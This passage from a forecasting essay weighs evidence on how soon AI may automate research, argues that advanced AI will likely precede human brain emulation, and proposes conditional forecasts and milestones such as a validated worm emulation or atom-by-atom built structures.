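Lifland and colleagues changed their minds mainly because of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic, which drew on internal data and staff interviews. According to *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. AI's contribution alone would then make progress about 1.7 times as fast as before (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures model had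 assigned less than a 4% chance to such a large effect by November.

This is important evidence, but it comes from one company, and the 80% is a guess. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the tests were, the estimated speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the low end, AI would have added almost nothing. METR claimed that growth in training compute couldn't explain the increase, but it removed the evidence for this from the public report. A faster pace is also not necessarily the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues looked for in September and did not find.

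Lifland and colleagues also extended several trends, which mostly gave dates between early 2027 and mid-2028. These results agree partly because many use data from Anthropic, including its employees' estimates of their own productivity.

Other writers disagree about how far to move the forecast dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi accepts that the dates should be earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests with clear right answers exaggerate what AI can do in messy real work. He reports that the length of tasks OpenAI's systems could complete with 80% success inside the company grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

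Recent forecasting records are a reason to suspect that the Forecasting Research Institute's dates are too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. However, 18 months of results aren't enough to determine how far to move a date in 2050.

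In all its recent forecasts, the AI Futures Project also assumes that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, as it explained in August. In November, Lifland and colleagues called for a pause or a substantial slowdown. If governments and companies follow that advice, the forecast for 2027 will go untested.

### The 1% forecast for uploading

The Metaculus user will_aldred (2024) asked, *Five years after AGI, will human mind uploading have happened?* In November 2025, the 76 people who had answered gave it a 1% chance.

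This seems at first to conflict with MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument that AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. If AGI arrives in 2030 and all research then goes ten times faster, by 2035 neuroscience would reach the stage it would otherwise reach in 2080. The late branch gives a 14% chance of an upload by 2080, so 1% looks much too low.

The two views are easier to reconcile if some of the work can't go faster. If AI can speed up only the work that accounts for half the wait for an upload, and makes that work ten times faster, about nine years of ordinary progress would take five. Neuroscience would then reach by 2035 the stage it would otherwise reach in 2039, and the late branch gives only about a 3% chance of an upload by 2039.

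The starting points also differ. MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins once AI does as much research as people. The first AGI might be too expensive to run in large numbers, so their decade could begin five years after it arrives.

Metaculus forecasters do expect some technologies to advance rapidly after AGI, so their doubt seems to be about uploading in particular. On a related question, they gave a 65% chance that treatments to extend life radically would be widely available within the same five years.

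The exact figure is weakly supported because it comes from 76 volunteers with no record on questions like this. The schedule may also have lowered it. Metaculus plans to settle the question on 1 January 2036, but it puts the first general AI system in October 2032, and five years after that would be October 2037. Anyone who expected Metaculus to keep to the schedule had an extra reason to answer "no".

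The 1% is compatible with the early branch, because if AGI arrived in 2030, the five years would end just as that branch began. The 1% counts only against the idea that uploading would follow AGI almost immediately.

### Will AI come before brain emulation?

Both the late start and the 1% fit a 2026 argument that advanced AI will arrive before brain emulation because emulation has more work left. AI already does some research, and many forecasters expect AGI within twenty years, but nobody has emulated a worm or mapped a whole mouse brain. Scanning a human brain in a year might take 16,000 fast light microscopes, far more than anyone has built.

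The second half of the argument estimates the shortest possible delay between AGI and mind uploading. AI could trace the neurons and write the software, but several physical steps would still have to happen in sequence. Neurons grown in a dish take one to three months to mature before experimenters can measure how they learn. Preparing brain tissue for scanning takes several weeks. Scanning destroys the brain, so a team could not go back for an important molecule it had failed to record. It would therefore want to succeed with at least one mouse before trying a person. A very optimistic total is about six months, but more than a year is more realistic.

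The case for AI coming first is strong at present levels of funding. The six-month figure is only a minimum because it assumes that the first attempt works and that AI can quickly discover how neurons change as they learn, which nobody knows how to do.

One objection is that emulation could come before AI if it received funding on the scale of the AI industry's. People who expect AI first usually accept this but doubt that anyone will spend so much. They may be right, but they are predicting what governments and investors will do, which is what Clarke got wrong about the Moon landing.

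A long pause in AI development could also change the order if neuroscience continued. Such a pause becomes more likely as more people believe that AGI is close and dangerous. Emulation is probably decades behind, so a pause of a year or two would make little difference, but one lasting several decades might let emulation catch up.

The definition of "advanced AI" matters here too. In the late branch, emulation has a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, compared with the roughly 40% chance of AGI implied by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. But if "advanced AI" means automating every occupation, AI Impacts' date of 2098 is only 27 years before the neuroscientists' median for a human emulation. These dates are so uncertain that the order could easily be reversed.

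It might be hard to say whether mind uploading or AGI came first, because a human emulation that ran cheaply and quickly could do most professional work and so might itself qualify as AGI. Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that mind uploading would happen before AGI. That figure could be low partly because some forecasters would count an upload as both.

### Conditional forecasts and claims about order

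A forecaster can make a separate conditional forecast for each branch. For example, she might give a 40% chance of a human emulation by 2055 if AI meets the Forecasting Research Institute's definition by 2035, and a 10% chance by 2075 if it doesn't. Someone who disagrees with her about AI can still use both numbers.

To make such forecasts checkable, she has to say who will decide whether the condition has been met. One solution is the Forecasting Research Institute's approach of asking whether most of a panel agrees that AGI exists. Once that is decided, only one of her two forecasts can be scored, because the condition for the other will be false.

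Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as causal claims. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of a forecast about the economy if the Democrats win an election, when people want to know whether the victory itself would affect the economy. Similarly, a world that builds AGI by 2035 may also have cheap computers and large research budgets, so uploading could be more likely in that world even if AGI itself did little to help.

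AI systems can't yet produce these forecasts reliably either. Astral Codex Ten reports that specialised AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions and found that they did significantly worse. The institute is working on a new test.

Claims about the order of events don't depend on dates. "Somebody will emulate a mouse before a human" can be right whether the mouse emulation comes in 2040 or 2140. If both events are clearly defined, anyone can check the claim when the first one happens. It also gives a practical warning sign, because people who accept it need not expect a human emulation while researchers are still struggling with mice.

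The safest predictions about the order of events are often the least useful. Almost everyone expects a mouse to be uploaded before a human, but that order is consistent with very different gaps between the two. The median estimates in the neuroscientists' survey were 60 years apart, while the argument that AI will come first allows for a gap of months once AGI exists. A prediction that a human will be uploaded before the first nanofactory is built would be more informative, but nobody has strong evidence for or against it.

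### Milestones that would change the estimate

Forecasters can also say in advance which results would change their minds, and by how much. A validated emulation of the worm *C. elegans* is an obvious candidate. The neuroscientists' medians give a 50% chance of a worm emulation by 2045 and a 10% chance of a human one by 2075. Suppose that 95% of the futures with a human emulation by 2075 also have a worm emulation by 2045. If the worm succeeds on time, the chance of a human emulation by 2075 becomes

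0.95 × 10% / 50% = 19%.

If it fails, the chance falls to 1%. Success can at most double the estimate, because success itself has a 50% chance. An emulation by 2035 would be more informative, since the neuroscientists gave that only a 10% chance.

The test would need rules that the modellers couldn't adjust afterwards. They could publish their model and the standard it has to meet, and another laboratory could then record worms the modellers had never seen. A model could forecast ordinary activity without copying the mechanism, so it should also predict what happens when an experimenter destroys a particular neuron. It should learn from experience as worms do. A reasonable standard is that the model differs from real worms no more than real worms differ from one another.

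Schons says that a fish or a fly may be easier to emulate than the worm. If so, researchers might emulate one of those first and never return to the worm, and failure with the worm would be less serious than the calculation suggests. The 95% figure would then be too high, and a validated emulation of any animal would be a better milestone. Even that would not show whether anyone could infer the properties of a human brain's neurons without recording them, or reproduce one person's memories.

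For matter replication, a comparable milestone would be a three-dimensional structure built atom by atom from a design published in advance. It might take a hundred placements in at least three layers, compared with nine in the CBN team's flat pattern. If each placement works 90% of the time and a team can't repair mistakes, it will complete all hundred about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99%, it will succeed 37% of the time. Repeated success would show that chemists had greatly reduced errors or learned to correct them.

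The team would have to image every layer before covering it, because a scanning tunnelling microscope detects only the surface. It would also need to publish its failed attempts, and a second laboratory would need to build the same structure, because one lucky result could otherwise be mistaken for a reliable method.

Such a structure would make general-purpose assemblers more plausible, but it would barely help predict when they will arrive, because someone could build it with a single slow microscope. A stronger milestone would be a machine that builds a working copy of one of its own tools and then uses the copy to place more atoms. If nobody reaches either milestone, a nanofactory would still be possible, because chemists might build one using DNA or proteins instead. Nobody has published probabilities for these steps, so forecasters can't yet repeat the calculation for the worm for matter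 replication.
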